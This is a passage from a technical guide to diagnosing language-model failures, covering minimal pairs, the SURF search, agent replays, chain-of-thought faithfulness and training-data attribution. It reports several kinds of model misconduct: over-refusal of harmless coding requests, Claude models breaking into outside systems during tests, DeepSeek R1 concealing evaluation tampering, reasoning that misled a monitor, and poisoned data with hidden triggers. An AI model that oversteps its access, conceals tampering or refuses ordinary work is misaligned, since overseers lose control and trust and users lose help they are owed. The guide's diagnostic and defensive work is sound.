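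Paraphrases show whether the model responds to a word or to its meaning. For the furniture shop's assistant, an engineer could replace "my lawyer will contact you" with "see you in court", and separately test "my daughter is a lawyer and loves the sofa". The trigger is the word if only the messages containing "lawyer" produce refunds, and the threat if both threats produce refunds but the message about the daughter does not.

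### When two features act together

Testing one feature at a time can miss a trigger that needs two. Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes invents a delivery date, and engineers suspect two features of customers' messages. They write 200 messages, make four versions of each, and get these hypothetical failure rates.

| | No order number | Order number |
|---|---|---|
| No request for a one-line answer | 1% | 2% |
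| Request for a one-line answer | 2% | 31% |

Adding either feature to a plain message raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, which looks like noise. If the two effects added up, a message with both features would fail 3% of the time. The interaction is the excess over that, 31 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 28 points. Its standard error is about 3.6 points if the four groups are treated as independent, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But an engineer who starts from a failing message and deletes either feature sees the rate drop from 31% to 2%, so each feature looks like the whole cause.

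*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring effects in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. In the example, adding an order number multiplies the odds of failure by 2 when there is no request for a short answer and by 22 when there is one, so the interaction is a factor of 11.

Whether two features interact can even depend on the scale used. If each alone raised the rate from 1% to 5%, and their effects on the odds multiplied, the two together would produce a rate of 21.5%. There is no interaction on the odds scale, but the rate is 12.5 percentage points above the 9% expected from adding the two effects. It is safest to report the rates for neither feature, each feature alone, and both.

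In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. A legal file in the same folder showed that the company's main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden only lowered the rate to 59%. The researchers then removed several other grounds for concern, including a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, and the same change of country cut the rate from 19% to 3%. When they left the misrepresentation cue in, changing the country cut the rate only from 18% to 13%.

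Aditya and Gerson conclude that strong reasons had masked the effect of a weaker one. This is plausible, but the evidence for the interaction is modest. If each rate came from 100 runs, the difference between a 16-point fall and a 5-point fall would be about 1.7 standard errors.

Two-by-two designs become impractical as suspects multiply. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied 12 features of scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message. The features included a threat to replace the model, a goal in its system prompt and the date. Some had up to eight settings, so a single scenario allowed over seven million combinations. The researchers instead set every feature at random in each run, collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 scenarios, and fitted the equation

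log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂).

Here *p* is the probability of the unwanted act, *b* is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature's setting. Because the settings are random, the other features balance out on average, and every run provides information about all twelve. Some of the largest effects came from instructions, such as those that gave the model a goal or discouraged acts people wouldn't approve of, and from a conflict between the model's goal and people's. But the equation has no terms for pairs of features, so a trigger like the one for invented delivery dates would look like two moderate, separate effects unless someone added a term for the pair.

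### Searching for failures with SURF

Minimal pairs need a failing input to start from. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such inputs before users do. It needs a written rubric describing the failure, access to the model's answers, and a list of attributes. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers extracted theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. The search works in rounds:

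1. The program draws up to five attributes at random for each new prompt. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and an LLM judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
4. The program adds the new cases to a buffer and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.
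5. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the buffered cases that contain it, and draws the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose the buffer holds three cases. The first scores 90 and combines "short question" with "names a law", the second scores 70 and combines "short question" with "about history", and the third scores 40 and has only "about history". Adding the scores for each attribute gives weights of 160 for "short question", 110 for "about history" and 90 for "names a law", so the next round draws "short question" 44% of the time. The search therefore concentrates on attributes that keep appearing in bad cases. Different searches converge on different failures, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel for up to 20 rounds, using as many as 108,000 prompts for one model and one kind of failure.

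The searches targeted five behaviours that are harmless in the right context: refusing, contradicting the user, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, answering with code, and using mathematics. The table shows what percentage of each search's 75 final outputs broke the rubric.

| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
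| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

Sonnet 4.5, for instance, refused to help write an ordinary shop function, apparently because the function's name and description mentioned vouchers and invoices. The percentages measure how well the search succeeded, not how often the model fails in normal use, so a score of 100 for refusals does not mean the model refuses most harmless requests.

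A search that keeps the worst of thousands of cases will also keep some flukes. To check for these, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 variations of each with the same substance, and sampled 100 answers to every variation. Average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly, so the failures are repeatable. However, an average over 20 variations can hide sharp switches like the one between "true" and "correct". When the researchers put Anthropic's published system prompts in front of the Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce. An engineer should therefore repeat a finding in the full product before treating it as something users encounter.

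Järviniemi and colleagues warn of a related trap they call circular analysis. Suppose a team adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees the misbehaviour decline. Almost any change might have had that effect, because the team had tuned everything else to work with the threat present. Resampling the original scenario doesn't remove this bias, but Järviniemi and colleagues reduced it by testing each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. An engineer with one failing prompt can make several irrelevant edits of similar size and check whether the suspect edit lowers the failure rate more than they do.

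### Changing the form of a whole test set

Researchers can also apply an edit that preserves meaning to an entire benchmark. Murray and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, a model that the research institute Ai2 made from Meta's Llama 3.1 and whose training data is public. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of answers used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it makes up the library's output.

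Wrapping ordinary word problems in LaTeX, without changing the questions, increased the use of SymPy by 50%. Accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. The behavior persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers.

In a second test, they reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". In Tülu 3's training data, tasks in that style come with instructions to reply tersely. The reformatted questions did not specify a kind of answer, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often replying with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. They also gave both versions of the questions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, and its answers changed little in length or accuracy.

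Qwen2 is the control. If the new format had just made the questions harder to read, both models should have done worse. But Qwen2 also differs from Tülu 3 in its pretraining, so the comparison can't show which part of Tülu 3's training is responsible. The LaTeX test had no comparison model, although the rise in SymPy use closely fits the pattern in the data.

### Replaying an agent from a chosen point

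An agent may fail only after hundreds of actions, and a fresh prompt won't reproduce that failure. The engineer can cut the transcript just before the bad action, change one fact in it, let the model continue many times, and count how often the action recurs. Continuing the unaltered transcript the same number of times gives the baseline. To test more than the next step, the engineer can have another language model imitate the replies of the agent's tools. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests bisecting long transcripts by restarting from different points. Restarting requires the saved messages and copies of the files as they were at each point.

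Anthropic used replays to revise a published diagnosis. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude models had got into outside computer systems during security tests that mistakenly had internet access. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning had often described the real internet as a simulation. In a September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

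If the false belief had caused the behaviour, evidence against it should have changed the behaviour. Anthropic went back to the point where Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and edited the preceding output to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped that course of action in every continuation, though in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

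A further test counts against the innocent reading of these results, which is that the model thought the systems "might be real" but were more likely simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The gap is somewhat inflated, because researchers asked the copies directly whether the outputs were real and nobody had asked the original. Anthropic's revised diagnosis is that the model interpreted evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, and pursued its task recklessly.

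Replays of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed that its behaviour depended on whether it had permission and hardly at all on whether the target was real. The original transcript alone could not distinguish these explanations. With a registration record showing that the target was an established business, the model acted against it 67% of the time, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

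Replays also showed that one encouraging result was unusual. In July, Anthropic had taken some encouragement from a single run in which a third model recognised a real company and stopped on its own. When researchers restarted that model from the same moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations.

The edits can distort the results. Starting this third model's reasoning with a neutral sentence raised its rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, which is a reason to include such a control. An edit's effect can also depend on its position. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's turns followed the reminder. Every replay also includes the earlier part of the transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may be a continuation of it.

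### What a model's own explanation is worth

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether it is faithful with a minimal pair, asking the same question with and without a hint at some answer. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models did this less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing hints they had demonstrably used, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes that models often invent a derivation to support the hinted answer. A factor's absence from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the factor had no effect.

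Stated reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, and that faithfulness varies with the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This is some reason to trust a long calculation more than a justification for a choice. To test whether the model needs its reasoning, an engineer can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, or replace it with filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) attributes these tests to Lanham and colleagues. If the answer doesn't change in any of them, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

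In diagnosis, a model's explanations of its behaviour are most useful as a source of hypotheses. *Model Incrimination* proposes a protocol for investigating models' motives that starts with generating hypotheses. An engineer can then test a stated reason by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) sets out this approach formally.

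Aditya and Gerson describe a case where changing the input supported the model's stated reason. DeepSeek R1 often concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with an evaluation, and in its reasoning it mentioned that the two were the same model and should be consistent. When the researchers made the culprit a whistleblowing employee instead, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. In other models, the same change reduced the rate by at most half.

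Kimi K2.5's stated reasons for its disclosures were harder to use as evidence of what caused them. In notes justifying its edits, where it could list every reason that applied, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethically troubling content lowered the disclosure rate by 30 points, while declaring the investors safe lowered it by only 11. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it put human rights first most often, which matched the experiments more closely than the notes did.

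A model's answers to follow-up questions also depend on how people word the questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the questioner promised to keep the reply private. Its stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning but only about 1% when it could. Anthropic still writes that it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most among its methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For claims about causes, though, Anthropic's results better support using replays, which don't rely on the model's account of itself.

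### What a trigger leaves unexplained

These experiments don't change the weights, so they can show what triggers a failure but not why the model learned it. An engineer can learn from the rewrites of "Is 2+5=7?" which wordings to avoid, but not which training examples taught Haiku to say no. Similarly, Anthropic identified conditions that stopped Mythos 5, but found no single root cause when it searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, which would require access to training data as well as to the models. A well-defined trigger does narrow that search. TURF, the companion program to SURF, uses the features of a failing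 prompt to look for training examples that pair those features with the unwanted behaviour.

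## Scoring training examples by their influence on a failure

An engineer who knows what triggers a failure can then look for the training examples that caused it. Data attribution methods score every training example by estimating how much it contributed to the failure.

### Retraining without one example

The ideal measurement is leave-one-out retraining. The engineer retrains the model on everything except one example, reruns the failing prompts and records the change. This directly tests whether the example contributed to the failure, but it is impractical for large datasets. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples and one-hour training runs, scoring the whole set would take more than eleven years.

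Two training runs on identical data also produce different models, because training shuffles the examples and may start from random weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the error of any prediction about retraining into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness. Dropping one example in 100,000 can easily affect the model less than changing the random seed does, so a fair comparison would need many runs with the example and many without it. Leave-one-out retraining also misses redundant causes, such as the furniture shop's 4,000 support transcripts, any one of which could be removed with almost no effect.

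### The influence function

Influence functions estimate how leaving one example out of the training data would change a model, without retraining it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. It traces the technique to a 1974 statistics paper by Hampel, and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang in 2017.

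Let L(*z*, θ) be the loss on training example *z* when the model has weights θ. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. We train the model to find the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over all *n* examples. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero.

Now suppose that *z* counts slightly more than before, by an amount ε. The minimum shifts to θ* + Δθ, where the gradient of the new total is again zero. For a small shift, this condition becomes

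*H*Δθ + ε∇L(*z*, θ*) = 0, so Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ*).

*H* is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight that records how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. An example can't move the weights far in directions where the loss curves steeply.

The failure enters through a measurement φ, such as the log-probability of the unwanted answer. Each example makes up 1/*n* of the average loss, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of φ gives

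change in φ after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*).

The three factors are the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. If the score is strongly negative, removing the example should make the unwanted answer less likely, although some papers reverse the sign.

The formula can be checked by hand on a model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its only weight is θ, its loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)², and the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 4. With φ = θ, the query gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the training gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 10 changes the mean by (1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

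If the number 10 counts with weight *w*, the mean is (6 + 10*w*)/(3 + *w*). The slope of this curve rises from 1.5 at *w* = 1 to 2.67 at *w* = 0, because the same change in *w* moves the mean more when the total weight is smaller. The estimate falls short because the formula uses the slope at *w* = 1 for the whole range.

The estimate is less accurate when a group is removed. The separate estimates for removing 3 and 10 are +0.25 and −1.5, which add up to −1.25. Removing both actually lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, which is twice the estimate. For a mean, the estimated effect of removing *k* of *n* numbers is (*n* − *k*)/*n* of the true change. The error is negligible when removing one example in 100,000 and reaches 10% when removing a tenth of the data. Neural networks have much less regular loss surfaces, and their estimates can be too large or too small.

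Adding scores also ignores interactions, so two datasets that are each enough to teach a habit can have a combined score close to zero.

The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum where *H* has an inverse, and language models break this assumption. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks to convergence, and that the networks' loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions. The standard remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of *H*. This makes the inverse exist but moves the result away from the leave-one-out effect. *H* is also too large to store for a model with 7 billion weights, since it would have 49 billion billion entries.

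### Methods that people use on language models

Practical methods either approximate *H*, ignore it, or abandon gradients altogether. They all return a ranking of the training examples.

| Method | Needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Weights, training data, failing outputs | Favours examples that share incidental content with the query |
| Gradient similarity, such as LESS | Weights, training data, failing outputs | Distorted by the length of examples |
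| Random projection, such as TRAK | The same, preferably from several trained models | Agrees weakly with actual retraining |
| Activation directions and probes | Activations, plus samples with and without the behaviour | Breaks down when the harmful examples look unlike the failure |
| LLM judge | Training text and a rubric | Misses effects that a reader can't see in the text |
| Text search | Training text and failing outputs | Misses paraphrases, flags harmless mentions |

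A high rank does not by itself show that an example caused the failure, because some example will rank highest even if none in the set taught the behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee report that deleting the top-ranked examples from a sample of the open model OLMo 3's fine-tuning data changed most behaviours no more than deleting random examples.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of *H* as a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the exact part would have about 281 trillion entries, while the two factors have 34 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the product, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from this correction and used K-FAC, which omits it. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200 graphics processors to run EK-FAC on 25,000 examples,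 which was more compute than any of their other methods took.

Gradient similarity replaces *H* with the identity matrix, so it compares the training gradient directly with the query gradient. It needs one gradient per example. LESS, published in 2024, usually works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It rescales the training gradients with the optimiser's running averages and compares them with the query gradient by cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size. Short answers produce larger gradients, so a plain dot product would rank short examples higher. Cosine similarity can also favour short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences for factual queries were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to rescaling the gradients, which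 gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

TRAK is based on datamodels, the method that stays closest to the ideal. To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, fit a linear equation that predicts the output from which examples were present, and use the coefficients as scores. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes TRAK as the more tractable approximation. TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and averages the results over several trained models. With *k* models, *N* training examples and *n* queries, it needs *k*(*N* + *n*) gradients.

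Training examples can also be scored with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Rosser and Lee had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed a behaviour and others that strongly avoided it, and trained a probe to separate the activations of the two sets. They then scored each training example by how far its average activation lay in the direction of the behaviour. Scoring takes one pass through the model per example and no gradients. But the score measures resemblance to the behaviour, and an example can resemble a behaviour the model already had before training on it.

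The LLM judge in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, read every training example and scored it from −5 to +5 against the rubric for the behaviour. This takes one model call per example for each behaviour. The scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One published prompt was meant to find the origin of the phrase "your feelings are valid", but most of the signals it listed concerned compliance and deference to authority. A judge following that prompt could rank the examples by a different trait.

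Text search takes the least compute of these methods and needs no access to the model. The standard formula, BM25, ranks training examples by the words they share with the failing output and gives rare words more weight. It works very well when a particular word identifies the relevant examples. For sentences that depend on words such as "himself", Sindlinger and colleagues found that all of BM25's top results were relevant, compared with at most 30% for any gradient method.

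### Agreement with actual retraining

The most demanding test of an attribution method is whether its scores predict the results of actual retraining. To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers remove a random share of the training data, retrain the model, and measure its loss on a test prompt. They repeat this for many random subsets. The score is the rank correlation between the measured losses and those the attribution scores predict. It is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if they are useless. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the test takes hundreds of training runs, so researchers run it only on fairly small models.

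Ilyas and Engstrom used this test on their own method, MAGIC. MAGIC saves the states that the model passes through during training, then works backwards from the final answer and adds up each example's effect at every step. This gives the exact derivative of the answer with respect to each example's weight in training, known as a metagradient. The method doesn't need a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. When they removed random 1% subsets of the instruction data for the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the older methods.

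MAGIC is still a straight-line estimate, and it becomes less accurate as removals grow towards 20% of the data, as the example of the mean suggests. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In the image test, MAGIC needed far less compute than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single query, but a hundred separate queries would take as much as several hundred training runs. An engineer can avoid much of this compute by averaging the failing prompts into one measurement φ. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, a single metagradient then predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and with many standard recipes it doesn't.

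The near-perfect correlations also depend on retraining with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that a score describes only the run on which it was computed, and that rankings may not carry over to another random seed. A team that deletes the suspect examples and retrains with a new seed can't rely on the prediction unless it averages scores over several seeds, which multiplies the computation. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) instead accounts for training randomness in its definition of influence, which it treats as a hypothesis test. The paper reports that its method, which takes one training run, reliably found planted examples that steered the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B.

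Scores that accurately predict the effect of removing random examples may not do so for a repair. A repair removes the highest-scoring examples, which are likely to resemble each other, and interactions between them would make the sum of their separate scores a poor estimate of the effect of removing them together.

### Recovering planted data

A test that takes much less compute is to mix known bad examples into harmless data, train once, and see whether a method ranks the bad ones first. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on this mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. For each method, they removed the 6,000 top-ranked examples and retrained.

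| Examples removed | Share of bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The second and third columns show that EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but that removing the examples it chose left twice as many misaligned answers. Even its advantage over random removal is doubtful. The difference is 1.8 points, about one standard error even if the 800 answers behind each rate are treated as independent, and those answers come from only eight questions. Some bad examples evidently do more damage than others, so counting how many a method finds isn't a substitute for retraining.

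The test also suits the judge, because reckless financial advice is easy to recognise and half the data was bad. Jiao and colleagues set a harder task in their benchmark, DATE-LM, which covers three uses of attribution: selecting training data, filtering out toxic data, and tracing facts to their sources. For the filtering task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. They then repeated the test after adding safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one.

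With Llama-3.2-1B, the look-alikes lowered the score of LESS from 0.70 to 0.48 and of EK-FAC from 0.61 to 0.33. A simple comparison of activations fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while WildGuard, a ready-made classifier that detects harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The similar style led the attribution methods to flag safe examples along with unsafe ones. Filtering the data by those rankings would remove some of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

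Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the training evidence, for example Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would no longer identify the relevant examples. For the same Llama model, text search retrieved 24% of the relevant examples in its top 50 and gradient similarity retrieved 58%. In the data selection task, however, training Llama 3 8B on examples chosen by gradient similarity gave slightly worse results than random selection on all three target tests and used eleven times as much compute. No method came first on every task. Given these results, an engineer should try text search and an LLM judge before computing gradients.

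### The dispute over influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the best-known criticism of influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture in which 8% of the examples were harmful, and the model then complied with 90% of harmful requests. They used three gradient-based methods to look for the training example most responsible. The top-ranked example was harmful at most 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. When they compared activations instead, it was harmful 97.7% of the time.

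They offer three explanations. Damping can overwhelm the curvature information, so that *H*⁻¹ is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to gradient similarity. This fits their results, since methods with and without the Hessian often performed similarly. It is also hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the methods' accuracy was unstable as training went on.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, but only the harmful data broke its safety training. This argument is weaker than it looks because the influence formula multiplies the shift in the weights by the query gradient. The direction of the shift therefore matters as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects. The study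 also didn't test EK-FAC.

MAGIC's exact calculation predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly on a language model where TRAK and EK-FAC failed, so the failures came more from the approximations than from the underlying idea. This doesn't help a team whose model is too large for the exact calculation.

Sindlinger and colleagues address a different part of the criticism by checking whether high-scoring examples have the property the model learned from them. They chose grammatical patterns such as "any" after a negation, removed every sentence they could find with the pattern, and trained GPT-2 models with and without those sentences. On the largest dataset, removal cut accuracy on the "any" pattern from 86% to 54%. They then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, and looked at the ten highest-scoring training examples for each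 test sentence.

At best, 86% of the top ten examples had the right pattern for words such as "few" after "there are", compared with 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top examples in the Wikipedia models mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The researchers conclude that influence functions find relevant examples on average. The models were small and each had only one training seed, but this is better evidence than tests on planted data, because the researchers first confirmed by retraining that the removed sentences mattered.

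They also scored each training example's influence on a correct sentence and on its incorrect counterpart, then subtracted one score from the other to cancel whatever the two sentences have in common. For two of the four patterns, the scores did not work well without the subtraction. The furniture shop's engineer could do the same with an improper refund promise and a proper refusal to the same customer.

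### Changing what the score measures

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single failing answer is a poor query because it contains much besides the failure. When asked about revenge, one of the paper's fine-tuned models recommended a black-market weapon and rambled about identity checks and free speech laws. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

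Their method replaces the query gradient with the gradient of a concept. They take a direction **v** in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and measure how each training example affects the activation along that direction. Simplifying the formula yields two scores that take much less compute. Projection difference is **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)], where **a** is the activation, *y* is the training answer to prompt *x*, and *y*′ is what the model would have answered before fine-tuning. The vector filter keeps only **v** · **a**(*x*, *y*).

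Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets (bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken mathematics and misaligned opinions), each half harmful and half benign. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones, retrained, and had an LLM judge score the model for evil from 0 to 100. Ranking by Concept Influence worked better than ranking by standard influence functions on all four datasets. When they instead trained only on the most influential examples from the insecure code dataset, the score rose from about 1 to about 10.

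Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the inverse Hessian, compared with 142 seconds for projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where the harmful examples are wrong sums that don't look evil. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data looks very different from the failure, and the two faster methods when they look similar. The comparison with standard influence functions is somewhat uneven, because Concept Influence is given a direction for the same trait that the judge later scores. An engineer has to name that trait correctly before the method can help.

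Li, Zhao and colleagues, who criticised influence functions, also proposed a replacement called representation gradient tracing, or RepT (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025, ICLR 2026). RepT builds a signature for each example from two vectors at one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which indicates how to change that activation to make the answer more likely. RepT scores a training example by the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the failing output.

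For Llama 2 7B, the table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted. The first two datasets each contained 250 planted examples out of 5,000, and the last contained 100 out of 1,000.

| Method | Harmful answers | Hidden trigger | False fact about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| LESS | 42.5 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| Influence function | 5.6 | 5.3 | 34.7 |
| Random choice | 5 | 5 | 10 |

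RepT took 22 minutes on this model, LESS took 34 minutes, and the influence function took 20 hours. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours. On a 70-billion-parameter model, 98.5% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful.

These numbers are impressive, but the tests favoured RepT. The hidden trigger was the prefix "TY", which a plain text search would also have found, but the six baselines did not include text search. The researchers also did not add safe replies to harmful requests, although similar-looking examples of this kind made activation methods less accurate in DATE-LM. They measured how well RepT recovered the planted examples, but did not remove the examples it flagged and retrain on the remaining data. Until someone runs those tests, the evidence supports using RepT only as a fast way to produce a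 shortlist.

### Training a model to report its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues take another approach in *DEBUGLM* (2026), preparing for diagnosis before a failure occurs. Developers divide the training data into sources and assign each source a tag, a special token added to the model's vocabulary. They also choose a debug token. During training, every example appears in two versions, one with the ordinary prompt and answer and the other with the debug token before the prompt and the source's tag after the answer. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus a weight β times the loss on the tagged version. After training, an engineer who puts the debug token before a failing prompt gets the answer followed by a tag.

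The researchers tested this with five datasets, four for supervised fine-tuning and one for reinforcement learning. On new questions from those datasets, the tag was right 95.9% of the time on average for Llama 3 8B and 95.7% for Qwen 3 8B. A separate small classifier, trained to guess the dataset from the finished answer, did slightly better, with 98.0% and 98.6%. DebugLM's advantage appeared when the researchers restricted answers to a single letter, because it stayed accurate while methods that match text had almost no text to match. It also worked with finer tags, including one for each of 199 fictional authors.

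The team has to make the important decisions before training, when nobody knows which failure will need tracing. A single tag for all the furniture shop's fine-tuning data would not help it find the 4,000 transcripts, but a separate tag for old support chats would. The team also has to keep the tags through every later stage of training and process each example twice. The method can't be added to a finished model, and data from before the tagging began has no tag. In the experiments, this included all of Llama 3's pretraining data, so the method could not trace a habit the model had learned from it.

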